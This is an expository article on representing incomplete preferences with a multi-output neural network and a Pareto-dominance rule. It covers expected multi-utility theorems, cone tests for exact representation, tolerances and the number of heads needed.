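# Can a neural network with several utility outputs and a Pareto-dominance rule implement incomplete preferences?

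## What does it mean to prefer by a set of utility functions?

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. A set of utility functions can describe such an agent. Each function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers one option to another only when no function in the set ranks the second higher and at least one ranks the first higher. A neural network with several numerical outputs seems well suited to this, because each output can serve as one utility function and the agent can act on a ranking only when the outputs agree on it. A designer might want this when an agent has to serve several aims and nobody has settled how much of one to give up for another.

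Whether a network has the preferences its designer intended is largely a mathematical question. Economists developed the relevant mathematics while studying people and committees.

### Lotteries and the completeness axiom

Take a finite set $X$ of outcomes. A lottery $p$ is a probability distribution over $X$, with $p(x)$ the probability of outcome $x$; a sure outcome is the lottery that gives it probability 1. A utility function $u$ attaches a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

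$$E_p(u)=\sum_{x\in X}p(x)\,u(x).$$

A 70% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has expected utility 7 and so beats a sure outcome worth 6.

The notation $p\succsim q$ means that the agent weakly prefers $p$ to $q$, that is, finds $p$ at least as good as $q$. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) defines the other attitudes from this relation. The agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$ when $p\succsim q$ holds and $q\succsim p$ does not. It is indifferent between them when both hold, and $p$ and $q$ are incomparable when neither holds.

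In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. The preferences must be transitive. They must satisfy independence, which means that mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change their ranking. They must be continuous, so that a small enough change in probabilities does not reverse a strict preference. They must also be complete, which means that given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

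Von Neumann and Morgenstern already thought it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate or even a convenient idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

### A small improvement that settles nothing

The standard example of incomparability is a choice between two careers. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career, such as the same job with a little more pay, ought to be better than the musical one. To many people it isn't, even though the raise improves the legal career.

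If a single number measured each career and the person were indifferent between law and music, the two numbers would be equal, and any raise in the legal salary would make the person prefer law. With two numbers per career, the person can still lack a preference after the raise. For example, one utility function might track comfort and another artistic fulfilment, with law scoring (8, 3) and music (4, 7). The better-paid legal job scores (8.1, 3). It is preferred to the old legal job because it is higher on comfort and equal on fulfilment, but it remains incomparable with music, which is lower on comfort and higher on fulfilment.

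Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think the careers do have a ranking that we don't know, others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better", and Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal. These disputes are about whether value itself has gaps. A designer who deliberately builds gaps into an agent's preferences can leave these disputes unresolved, because the designer is treating the preference relation as a specification to meet.

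### From one utility to a set of them

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the first systematic treatment of utility without completeness, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It kept a single utility function $u$, which only has to match the preferences the agent has. If the agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, then $E_p(u)>E_q(u)$; if it is indifferent, the two are equal. The converses need not hold. In the career example, the sum of the two scores is such a function. It gives 11 to law, 11 to music and 11.1 to the better-paid legal job, so it correctly ranks the better-paid legal job above the original one. But it also ranks the better-paid legal job above music, a preference the agent doesn't have.

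One theorem in that paper was false as printed. Aumann's (1964) correction, also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger continuity-type assumption. A network with finitely many outputs that score outcomes falls under the finite case, so the correction requires no change to the design.

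Maximising a utility function of Aumann's kind always selects an undominated option, meaning one that no other available option beats. But the single function does not show where the agent is undecided, so nobody can recover the original preferences from it. Evren gives this as the reason economists moved on to sets of functions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hinted at that idea. They wrote that dropping comparability would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but called it complicated and less satisfactory and did not develop it. McCarthy and colleagues name Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* as perhaps the earliest explicit example of the general idea. The paper circulated in 1986 and was published as Bewley (2002).

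Bewley's subject was uncertain belief. His decision maker faces states of the world, such as rain or no rain, without a single probability for each. Drop completeness from the usual axioms for that setting and what comes out is a closed convex set $\Pi$ of probability distributions over states. (Convex means that the set also contains every blend of its members.) The decision maker prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

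$$E_\pi[x]>E_\pi[y]\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi.$$

Suppose the probability of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and a bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 otherwise. The bet's expected value ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, while staying out is worth 0, so the decision maker prefers neither option to the other. Bewley used this to explain why people who disagree rarely bet against each other. They will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it exceeds the other's highest.

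For incomplete tastes, as opposed to beliefs, *Multiperson Utility* (Shapley and Baucells, 1998) gave conditions under which a family of linear functions on lotteries represents an incomplete preference. Its general result required an extra technical assumption about the shape of the preference relation, with no obvious interpretation in terms of how people choose. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) then derived a representation by utility functions from the familiar axioms.

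### The representation theorem

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues concerns a relation $\succsim$ on lotteries with four properties:

- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$.
- Independence: if $p\succsim q$, then $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)r\succsim\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r$ for every lottery $r$ and every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.
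- Continuity: if $p_n\succsim q_n$ at every step of two converging sequences of lotteries, the limits keep that ranking.

A relation has all four properties if and only if there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p\succsim q\iff E_p(u)\ge E_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u\in U.$$

Unlike in Aumann's theory, the implication here runs in both directions, so an observer can use $U$ to determine which pairs the agent ranks and which it leaves unranked.

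For finitely many outcomes, the argument is geometric. Independence and continuity together make the ranking of $p$ and $q$ depend only on the direction of the difference $p-q$, which lists the probabilities that the agent would gain or lose by having $p$ in place of $q$. The differences that count as weak improvements form a convex cone, because scaling one up or down gives another, and by transitivity so does adding two together. Continuity makes the cone closed. Any closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each consisting of the differences $d$ with $\sum_x d(x)u(x)\ge 0$ for some list of numbers $u$, which is a utility function. The difference $p-q$ lies in the cone exactly when it lies in all the half-spaces, and this is the displayed formula. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the finite version in this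 form and add that preferences are complete exactly when a single function can replace $U$.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo Sr., 2002), a pseudonymous draft of the 2004 paper, also covers infinite outcome spaces if they are compact (roughly, bounded and containing their own limit points). The functions in $U$ are then continuous. This suits neural networks, whose inputs are usually feature vectors from a bounded range and whose outputs usually vary continuously with them. Without such restrictions, a preference that satisfies weaker continuity conditions may have no representing set, as McCarthy and colleagues proved for spaces of uncountable dimension.

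The theorem does not guarantee that $U$ is finite, but a network can have only finitely many outputs. Other sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences, and the next section explains precisely how these sets are related.

Economists and philosophers now call the framework expected multi-utility. Its use has spread well beyond consumer choice. For example, *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) applies it to comparisons between populations of different sizes.

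### Sets of beliefs and sets of tastes

People sometimes call any unanimity rule of this kind "Bewley-style", including rules over sets of utilities. These rules are similar in that they compare expected payoffs, which are calculated from probabilities and utilities. But Bewley fixes one utility function and varies the probabilities, whereas Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok fix the probabilities and vary the utility function. Evren describes this as the difference between indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes.

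The two kinds of agent differ once the probabilities are known. If Bewley's decision maker learns that the chance of rain is exactly one half, every bet on rain becomes comparable with every other, because Bewley's theory keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's for objective probabilities. An agent with a set of utilities can know everything about both careers, with no chance involved, and still be unable to rank them. Evidence that would narrow a set of beliefs leaves this agent's set of tastes unchanged. Some models combine both kinds of set, but a network whose outputs are scores for outcomes represents a set of tastes.

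The formulas also treat ties differently. Bewley requires $x$ to have strictly higher expected utility than the alternative under every probability distribution in the set. Under the theorem for tastes, $p$ is strictly preferred to $q$ if at least one function ranks $p$ higher and none ranks $q$ higher. A rule like Bewley's would leave the raise from (8, 3) to (8.1, 3) unranked because the second score is tied.

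The formula is the same whatever the set of utility functions represents. Manolo Sr. mentions coalitions, where each function belongs to one member and the group prefers only what no member opposes. Danan and colleagues point to a case where the preferences are complete but an observer has only partly identified them. A designer who is unsure which utility function is right is in a similar position.

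### The network

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, built a network of the kind in question. It receives an option as a list of features and passes it through a shared body, an ordinary stack of layers that turns the features into an internal description $h(a)$ of the option $a$. A final linear layer reads several scores off that description. With $K$ scores, the $k$-th is

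$$f_k(a)=w_k\cdot h(a)+b_k,$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are that score's own and everything inside $h$ is common to all of them. Each score is a head. The same network, with the same weights, processes every option on offer, and a fixed rule then compares the resulting score vectors.

That rule is componentwise dominance, or Pareto dominance. Option $a$ dominates option $b$ when $a$ scores at least as high on every head and higher on at least one. For two heads, the possibilities are as follows:

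| Scores of $a$ | Scores of $b$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | (6, 3) | $a$ preferred |
| (8, 4) | (8, 3) | $a$ preferred |
| (8, 4) | (8, 4) | indifferent |
| (8, 4) | (5, 7) | incomparable |

With one head the last row could never occur, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier therefore used two heads in their experiments, which is enough to move from a total order to a partial one. They wanted to predict which subset of a menu someone picks, so their network predicts the set of all undominated options. An agent that has to choose a single option can act on the ranking when one option dominates, but when none does, it needs a further rule, such as Bewley's proposal to stay with the status quo.

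For lotteries, the heads can score either individual outcomes or whole lotteries. If they score outcomes and a separate step averages the scores by probability, the easy half of the representation theorem implies that the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms, whatever the network's weights. Such a network always has some set of utility functions, and the only open question is whether it has the right one. If the heads instead score a description of the whole lottery, the dominance rule still guarantees reflexivity and transitivity, but a nonlinear network may violate independence, so the averaging design is easier to compare with a set of utility functions.

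### What "faithful" means

The intended set is the set of utility functions whose unanimous rankings the designer wants the agent to follow. A network is faithful to the intended set when, for every pair of lotteries, its heads give the same result as that set, whether that is a preference for one lottery, indifference, or incomparability.

A network can fail this standard through a false preference, where it ranks a pair that the intended set leaves incomparable. In the earlier example, law scores (8, 3) and music scores (4, 7). If those are the intended scores but training produces two heads that each blend them, the first with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the second with 0.6 and 0.4, law gets (7.5, 6.0) and music gets (4.3, 5.2). Law scores higher on both heads, so the network ranks it above music. A network can also fail through a false incomparability, where it doesn't rank a pair that the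 intended set ranks. If two options have intended scores (8, 4) and (6, 1), the first is better on both. Adding a stray third head equal to the first score minus the second blocks this ranking, because it gives 4 to the better option and 5 to the worse one.

The standard has to cover both strict preferences and incomparable pairs. Aumann's single utility, treated as a network with one output, gets every strict preference right but turns every incomparable pair into a ranking or a tie.

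The standard applies to the comparisons the heads make, not to the agent's observed behaviour. Bewley pointed out that choice behaviour cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. This is because a person who picks $x$ over $y$ either will or will not switch for a small bribe, and each response by itself fits some complete ranking. An agent that takes the legal job may prefer it, or may have had no preference and needed to do something.

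## When do several outputs represent the intended set exactly?

A network represents its intended set of utility functions exactly only if the two agree on every pair of lotteries. Even three outcomes give infinitely many pairs, so a designer can't check them one at a time. But if the network scores a lottery by averaging its outcome scores, weighted by probability, the designer can test for exact representation by comparing two geometrical objects, one built from the network's output heads and the other from the intended utility functions.

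### Only the difference between two lotteries matters

Write $u_1,\dots,u_K$ for the heads, each of which is a list with one number per outcome. Head $k$ gives $p$ at least as high a score as $q$ when

$$E_p(u_k)-E_q(u_k)=\sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,u_k(x)\ \ge 0.$$

The condition is $d\cdot u_k\ge 0$ for every head $k$, where $d=p-q$ and the dot stands for the sum over outcomes. As in the representation theorem, only the direction of $d$ matters. If the heads rank a sure $x$ above an even gamble on $y$ and $z$, they must keep that ranking when each lottery is mixed equally with a sure $w$, because the mixing only halves $d$.

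The entries of $d$ add up to zero, since the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every score of a head therefore doesn't change how that head compares the lotteries, because the extra term is $c$ times zero.

Now consider which functions $v$ could join the heads without changing any verdict. Such a function must never oppose a ranking on which the heads already agree. Any weighted sum

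$$v=a_1u_1+\dots+a_Ku_K+c,\qquad a_k\ge 0,$$

passes, because $d\cdot v$ is then a sum of non-negative terms whenever every $d\cdot u_k$ is non-negative. These functions make up the utility cone of the heads.

No function outside the cone passes. The cone is closed and convex, so a flat surface separates it from any $v$ outside it. This means some list $d$ has $d\cdot v<0$ while $d\cdot w\ge 0$ for every $w$ in the cone. The cone contains the constant functions 1 and −1, so the entries of $d$ must add up to zero. Since $d$ is also non-zero, it is a scaled difference between two lotteries, $p$ and $q$. The positive entries form $p$ and the negative ones, with their signs flipped, form $q$, each rescaled to add up to 1. The heads weakly prefer $p$ to $q$, but $v$ gives $p$ the lower score, so adding $v$ would remove that ranking.

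### The uniqueness theorem

It follows that two sets of utility functions produce the same preferences over lotteries if and only if they have the same utility cone. If the preferences match, every function in each set respects all the rankings of the other set and so lies in the other set's cone.

This is the uniqueness theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Leonetti (2022, *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*) proves that if $U$ and $V$ represent the same relation, then $\langle U\rangle=\langle V\rangle$, where $\langle U\rangle$ is the closed convex set generated from $U$ by positive scaling and adding constants. The proof covers any finite or countably infinite set of outcomes, provided each lottery has finitely many possible results. Danan and colleagues give the version for finitely many outcomes and its dual, in which the cone of differences that count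 as weak improvements is also unique. The utility cone consists of all functions that give each of those differences a non-negative value.

The definition of the utility cone includes limit points. These add nothing for finitely many heads, because the set of their weighted sums already contains its limit points, but they can add functions when the intended set is infinite. Danan and colleagues construct a case with four outcomes, where one aim has the utility function $(-1,1,0,0)$ and the other has a disc of functions $(1,s,t,-1-s-t)$ with $s^2+t^2\le 1$. The function $(1,-1,1,-1)$ is not a non-negative weighted sum of these, even with a constant added. But such sums can get arbitrarily close to it if the weights grow without bound, so it agrees with every unanimous ranking and belongs in the cone.

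### The test for exactness

So $K$ heads are exact if and only if their utility cone equals that of the intended set. The two cones are equal exactly when every intended function lies in the cone of the heads and every head lies in the cone of the intended set.

Each faulty network in the career example fails one of them. The first had two heads that blended comfort and fulfilment with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Both heads lie in the intended cone, but comfort equals $\tfrac43$ of the first head minus $\tfrac13$ of the second, and the negative weight puts it outside the heads' cone. The second network had a stray head, equal to comfort minus fulfilment, that lies outside the intended cone.

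A finite number of heads always generates a cone with finitely many flat faces. By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, a cone has finitely many generators exactly when it is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Aryal (2025) uses this theorem in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* for preferences over finitely many alternatives. A network can therefore be exact only if the intended cone has finitely many generators, and no number of heads $K$ is enough for a cone with a curved boundary. Danan and colleagues point to a finiteness axiom of Dubra and Ok (2002) that characterises the preference relations meeting this requirement in terms of preferences alone.

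The intended set can still be infinite. Suppose a designer says that comfort should get a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and fulfilment the rest. This allows infinitely many utility functions, but each is a weighted average of the functions at 0.3 and 0.7, so two outputs represent the set exactly.

Making the set of utilities convex by adding mixtures of the original heads therefore doesn't change the preferences it represents. In the career example, a third head that averages comfort and fulfilment gives 5.5 to both law and music, and 5.55 to the better-paid legal job. That job and music are still incomparable, because the two original heads rank them in opposite orders. Replacing the original heads with mixtures, however, can make incomparable options comparable.

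The heads of an exact network may not look like the intended functions. A head equal to three times comfort plus seven ranks options the same way as comfort, and a network with twenty heads can have exactly the same preferences as one with two.

### Same span, different preferences

If a linear regression on the heads fits each intended function perfectly, then each function lies in the heads' linear span, the set of weighted sums whose weights can have either sign. This does not establish that the heads represent the intended set exactly.

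Suppose there are three outcomes, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change its comparisons, so we can set the score of $z$ to 0 and write each head as a pair, its score for $x$ followed by its score for $y$. The heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) span every possible pair, as do (1, 0) and (1, 1). To compare a sure $x$ with an even gamble on $y$ and $z$, we subtract the gamble's probabilities of $x$ and $y$ from those of the sure $x$, which gives (1, −0.5).

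| Head | Sure $x$ | Even gamble on $y$ and $z$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

An agent with heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no preference here, but one with heads (1, 0) and (1, 1) prefers $x$. A regression would reconstruct (0, 1) perfectly as (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so only the negative coefficient would reveal the problem.

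The span determines only which pairs the agent is indifferent between, because all heads tie on a pair exactly when every weighted sum of them ties. For example, a single head $u$ ranks everything. Adding $-u$ as a second head leaves the span the same, but the agent no longer has any strict preferences.

The same contrast appears in John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem, which applies when a society and all its members have complete preferences over lotteries. If society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, possibly with negative weights. If society also weakly prefers whatever all its members weakly prefer, the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative. Danan and colleagues extend both results to incomplete preferences, and a dominance rule needs the version with non-negative weights.

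### Where the averaging has to happen

All of this assumes that a head's score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues call such a function mixture-preserving.

A network that takes the probabilities themselves as inputs can easily violate independence. Suppose that every head computes

$$f(p)=\max\big(0,\ p(x)-0.5\big)+0.1\,p(y),$$

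which takes a single rectified linear unit, the most common building block of neural networks. A sure $x$ scores 0.5 and a sure $y$ scores 0.1, so the agent prefers $x$. Now mix each of them half and half with $z$. The mixture that contains $x$ scores 0 and the one that contains $y$ scores 0.05, so the preference reverses. No set of utility functions over outcomes produces this pattern.

Independence is a requirement on preferences over probabilistic mixtures of outcomes, and it would be an odd requirement for other kinds of mixture. For example, McCarthy and colleagues note that few people's preferences over the proportions of coffee, milk and sugar in a cup satisfy it. A network's outputs can depend non-linearly on the features of an outcome, as long as they are linear in the probabilities.

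Because the network's final layer is linear, averaging the internal descriptions $h(x)$ of the outcomes and then applying the heads gives the same result as averaging the final scores. Averaging the input features instead would make an even gamble on salaries of 0 and 100 indistinguishable from a sure salary of 50, so the agent couldn't have any attitude to risk.

Which transformations of the scores are safe also depends on whether they are applied before or after averaging. After averaging, a designer can apply any strictly increasing function to each head, and a different one to each, because dominance depends only on which of two numbers on the same head is larger. Before averaging, the only safe changes are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 0.6 and 1. The sure 0.6 beats an even gamble on 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. If the network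 squares the scores before averaging, the sure outcome drops to 0.36 while the gamble still averages 0.5, so the gamble is preferred. A sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, can reverse preferences in the same way if someone applies it to the outcome scores of a finished network to keep them bounded.

Operations that combine several heads are riskier. A softmax across the heads makes each option's scores add up to 1. An option can then score higher than another on one head only by scoring lower on a different head, so no option dominates another. Subtracting an option's average score from each of its heads has the same effect.

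Most of these restrictions no longer apply if the agent never faces chance. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier's network, for example, compares objects described by features, without probabilities. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to a head then doesn't change which objects dominate which, and the cones don't have to be equal. The heads only have to reproduce the partial order of the objects, and the number of heads needed is its order dimension.

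### Weak, Pareto and strict dominance

A designer also has to choose a comparison rule. Besides Pareto dominance there is weak dominance, which needs only a score at least as high on every head, and strict dominance, which needs a higher score on all of them. For the original legal job, with scores (8, 3), the three rules give the following results:

| Alternative | Weakly dominates (8, 3) | Pareto-dominates it | Strictly dominates it |
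|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | yes | no | no |
| (8.1, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (8.1, 3.1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (8.1, 2.9) | no | no | no |

Weak dominance is the relation $\succsim$ in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, and Pareto dominance is its strict part. Weak dominance is closed, as the theorem's continuity axiom requires, but a small change in one output can turn a strict preference into incomparability. For example, the raise from (8, 3) to (8.1, 3) is a strict improvement, yet the two jobs become incomparable if fulfilment drops to 2.999.

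Bewley and Evren use strict dominance to represent strict preferences that are open, meaning that if the agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, it still does after any small enough change to either lottery. Evren proves that, when the space of outcomes is compact, any open, transitive strict preference that satisfies independence and ranks at least one pair can be represented by strict dominance on a compact set of utility functions. A finite set of heads is always compact. In the companion theorem for weak preferences, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries only when all the functions tie, and the lotteries are incomparable unless the functions all tie or all strictly favor the same one. The raise to (8.1, 3) therefore stays unranked, as under Bewley's rule. Evren concedes that this is a normative disadvantage, but accepts it because the representation makes undominated options easier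 to find.

A relation can have both properties only if it is complete or ranks nothing strictly. Evren derives this from a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler. It follows that if a network using Pareto dominance leaves some pairs of lotteries incomparable and ranks at least one pair strictly, then one of its heads gives exactly the same utility to both lotteries in some strictly ranked pair.

Evren explains that Edi Karni and Tsogbadral Galaabaatar avoid the clash by treating strict and weak preference as separate relations. Their agent has an open strict preference and a closed weak preference, and the strict preference isn't simply the strict part of the weak one. A designer who copies this has to specify which relation governs choice, because the two can leave different options undominated.

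The cone test also works for strict dominance, provided at least one outcome scores strictly higher than another on every head. Otherwise the agent has no strict preferences, and very different cones give the same empty relation. One dead head, which gives every outcome the same score, is enough to cause this by accident. The same head is harmless under Pareto dominance because constants are already in the cone.

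For strict dominance, Evren also shows how to tell whether two compact sets of functions represent the same strict preference. We pick one pair of lotteries that the agent strictly ranks and rescale every function so that the better lottery scores 1 and the worse one 0. The two sets then represent the same preference exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, meaning the same mixtures and limits of mixtures.

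### Ties and tolerances

In a trained network, the choice between Pareto and strict dominance matters less than the theory suggests, because the two rules differ only when options tie exactly on some output. A score depends on thousands of weights or more, and two different options get the same score only for very special values of those weights. Most exact ties come from the network's design, for example when a function caps scores at a maximum.

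This is a problem for preferences that depend on ties. A designer may intend the raise to leave fulfilment at 3, but the trained head will return something like 2.9998 or 3.0002. In the first case the network fails to rank the better-paid job above the old one, whichever rule it uses. Suppose one option is clearly better on one of $K$ heads and the designer intends ties on the others. If each intended tie is equally likely to break either way, independently of the rest, the network ranks the pair correctly with probability $2^{-(K-1)}$, which is one half for two heads and one sixteenth for five. Two options meant to be exactly equal get a spurious ranking with the same probability. These figures are only a rough guide because the heads share a body, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

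The cleanest remedy is to make the tie exact by building the fulfilment head so that salary cannot affect its output. A more common idea is to allow a positive tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that the agent weakly prefers $p$ to $q$ when no head scores $p$ lower by more than $\varepsilon$. Small errors then no longer block a ranking, but preferences stop being transitive. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.05$ and three options have salary and fulfilment scores of (8, 3), (8.1, 2.96) and (8.2, 2.92). The agent strictly prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but it has no preference between the third and the first, because the two fulfilment losses of 0.04 add up to more than the tolerance. Seventy-five such steps, each to an option the agent strictly prefers to the last, would reduce fulfilment from 3 to 0.

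With three heads, strict preferences can even form a cycle. Using the same tolerance, the agent strictly prefers (5.06, 4.97, 4.97) to (5, 5, 5), (5.03, 5.03, 4.94) to (5.06, 4.97, 4.97), and (5, 5, 5) to (5.03, 5.03, 4.94). In each comparison, the preferred option scores 0.06 higher on one head and 0.03 lower on the other two. Two heads can't produce a cycle, because one score must rise by more than 0.05 and the other can fall by at most 0.05, so the sum of the scores rises at every step. For $K$ heads, a designer can rule out cycles by requiring a gain of more than $(K-1)\varepsilon$ on some head, although transitivity still fails.

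With a negative tolerance, the agent strictly prefers $p$ to $q$ only when $p$ is higher on every head by more than a safety margin $m$. This relation is transitive, since margins add up along a chain. It can't serve as a weak preference, because no option is higher than itself by a margin, so the designer has to define indifference separately. It also violates independence. If $p$ is higher than $q$ by 0.08 on every head and $m$ is 0.05, the agent prefers $p$. Mixing each of them half and half with the same third lottery reduces the gap to 0.04, so the agent no longer prefers the mixture containing $p$.

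So neither kind of tolerance corresponds to any set of utility functions. Both also depend on the scale of each head. Multiplying a head's output by ten has no effect on plain dominance, but it makes a fixed tolerance ten times stricter on that head, or a fixed margin ten times easier to clear.

### When beliefs are incomplete too

So far the probabilities have been given. An agent may also lack a single probability distribution over states of the world, as Bewley's decision maker does. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences via Convex Vector Optimization*, combine both kinds of gap. Their agent has $r$ utility functions and $s$ priors, meaning candidate probability distributions, and weakly prefers $Y$ to $Z$ when

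$$E_Q[u(Y)]\ge E_Q[u(Z)]\quad\text{for every utility } u \text{ and every prior } Q.$$

Each option then has $rs$ scores, one for each pair of a prior and a utility function, and the agent applies weak dominance to all of them.

Suppose the probability of rain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. An outdoor job scores 2 on comfort if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, and 6 on fulfilment either way. An indoor job scores 4.5 on comfort and 5 on fulfilment in any weather. Expected scores are linear in the probabilities, so if one job scores at least as high as the other on a given measure under both extreme priors, it does so under every prior in between.

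| Prior and utility | Outdoor job | Indoor job |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 0.4, comfort | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Rain 0.7, comfort | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Rain 0.4, fulfilment | 6 | 5 |
| Rain 0.7, fulfilment | 6 | 5 |

The second row makes the jobs incomparable. A network with only two heads and a compromise prior of 0.55 would give the outdoor job 4.7 on comfort and wrongly rank it first.

The designer doesn't have to train $rs$ separate outputs. If the priors are known, the network can learn $r$ scores for each outcome and average them under each of the $s$ priors. Each pair of a score $u$ and a prior $Q$ still counts as a separate head in the final comparison, with the value $Q(\omega)\,u(x)$ for outcome $x$ in state $\omega$. The cone test also applies to these products if options can yield lotteries within each state, but it now has a free constant for each state.

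Some incomplete preferences of this kind do not come from pairing every prior in one list with every utility function in another. Nau drops completeness from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtains a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state. At least one member of the set must pair a probability distribution with a utility function that is the same in every state. Representing the preference by such pairs alone requires a stronger axiom, and even then the set may not contain every combination of their distributions and utility functions. Rudloff and Ulus note that their main results still hold for an arbitrary finite list of pairs.

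Pairing every belief with every value can change the ranking when beliefs and values come from the same people. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and cares only about comfort, while another puts it at 0.7 and cares only about fulfilment. With one head for each adviser, the outdoor job scores (5.6, 6) and the indoor job (4.5, 5), so the agent prefers the outdoor job, as both advisers do. A network with a head for each of the four combinations leaves the jobs unranked, because at least one combination that neither adviser holds favours the indoor job.

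## How many outputs are needed?

A designer has to fix the number of outputs before training. A few are often enough if the agent will only compare sure outcomes, although finding the smallest number can be very hard. The agent may need far more if it will also compare lotteries over the same outcomes.

### Sure outcomes

A partial order on a finite list of items, no two of them equally good, ranks some pairs and leaves the rest incomparable. Without probabilities, the minimum number of outputs needed to represent it is its order dimension, which is the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those in the partial order. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the concept in 1941. *Planarity and Dimension I* (Blake, Hodor and colleagues, 2025) calls it arguably the most widely studied measure of complexity for partial orders.

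*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) applies order dimension to agents that learn from human judgements. The items are trajectories, records of the states an agent passes through and the actions it takes. A person may rank two trajectories or find them incomparable. A utility function with $m$ components is compatible with these preferences when weak dominance across its components gives the person's verdict on every pair of trajectories, which is faithfulness restricted to sure outcomes. The paper proves that the smallest number of components a compatible utility can have is the order dimension. To build such a utility, we take a smallest set of rankings whose shared comparisons make up the original order, and let each component score an item by its position in one of them. Conversely, the components of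 any compatible utility give $m$ rankings with this property, so $m$ can't be below the dimension. This holds even when scores are tied, because we can break a tie on one component by looking at the next, and so on in a circle, without changing the comparisons that all the rankings share.

### Six items that need three heads

Suppose an employer cares about three languages and prefers one candidate to another only if the first speaks everything the second speaks and more. Candidate $a_i$ speaks only language $i$, and candidate $b_i$ speaks every language except $i$. Then the employer prefers $b_j$ to $a_i$ exactly when $i$ and $j$ differ, and all other pairs are incomparable. The table shows one set of scores that works with three heads, and two attempts with only two heads.

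| Candidate | Three heads | Two heads, attempt A | Two heads, attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| $a_2$ | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| $b_1$ | (1, 3, 3) | (2, 5) | (1, 5) |
| $b_2$ | (3, 1, 3) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| $b_3$ | (3, 3, 1) | (4, 4) | (3, 4) |

With three heads, $b_2$ scores higher than $a_1$ on every head, as it should. Candidates $a_1$ and $b_1$ are incomparable because $a_1$ scores higher on the first head and lower on the other two. A simpler network could score each language 1 or 0, but $a_1$ and $b_2$ would then tie on two heads, and training rarely preserves exact ties.

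Two heads can't do the job. For $a_i$ and $b_i$ to be incomparable, some head has to score $a_i$ above $b_i$. There are three such pairs, so with two heads, one head must do this for two of them, say the first and second. The order also puts $a_2$ below $b_1$ and $a_1$ below $b_2$, so on that head

$$u(a_1)>u(b_1)\ge u(a_2)>u(b_2)\ge u(a_1),$$

which is impossible. The designer can still choose which kind of error to accept. Attempt A gets 14 of the 15 pairs right but ranks $b_3$ above $a_3$, a false preference. Attempt B also gets 14 right but leaves $a_3$ and $b_1$ unranked, a false incomparability.

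The same construction with $n$ languages gives $2n$ candidates and needs $n$ heads. Mathematicians call this order the standard example, and any order that contains it needs at least $n$ heads. An order without a large standard example can still need many heads. Blake and colleagues point to families of orders whose dimension grows without limit although none contains a standard example above some fixed size.

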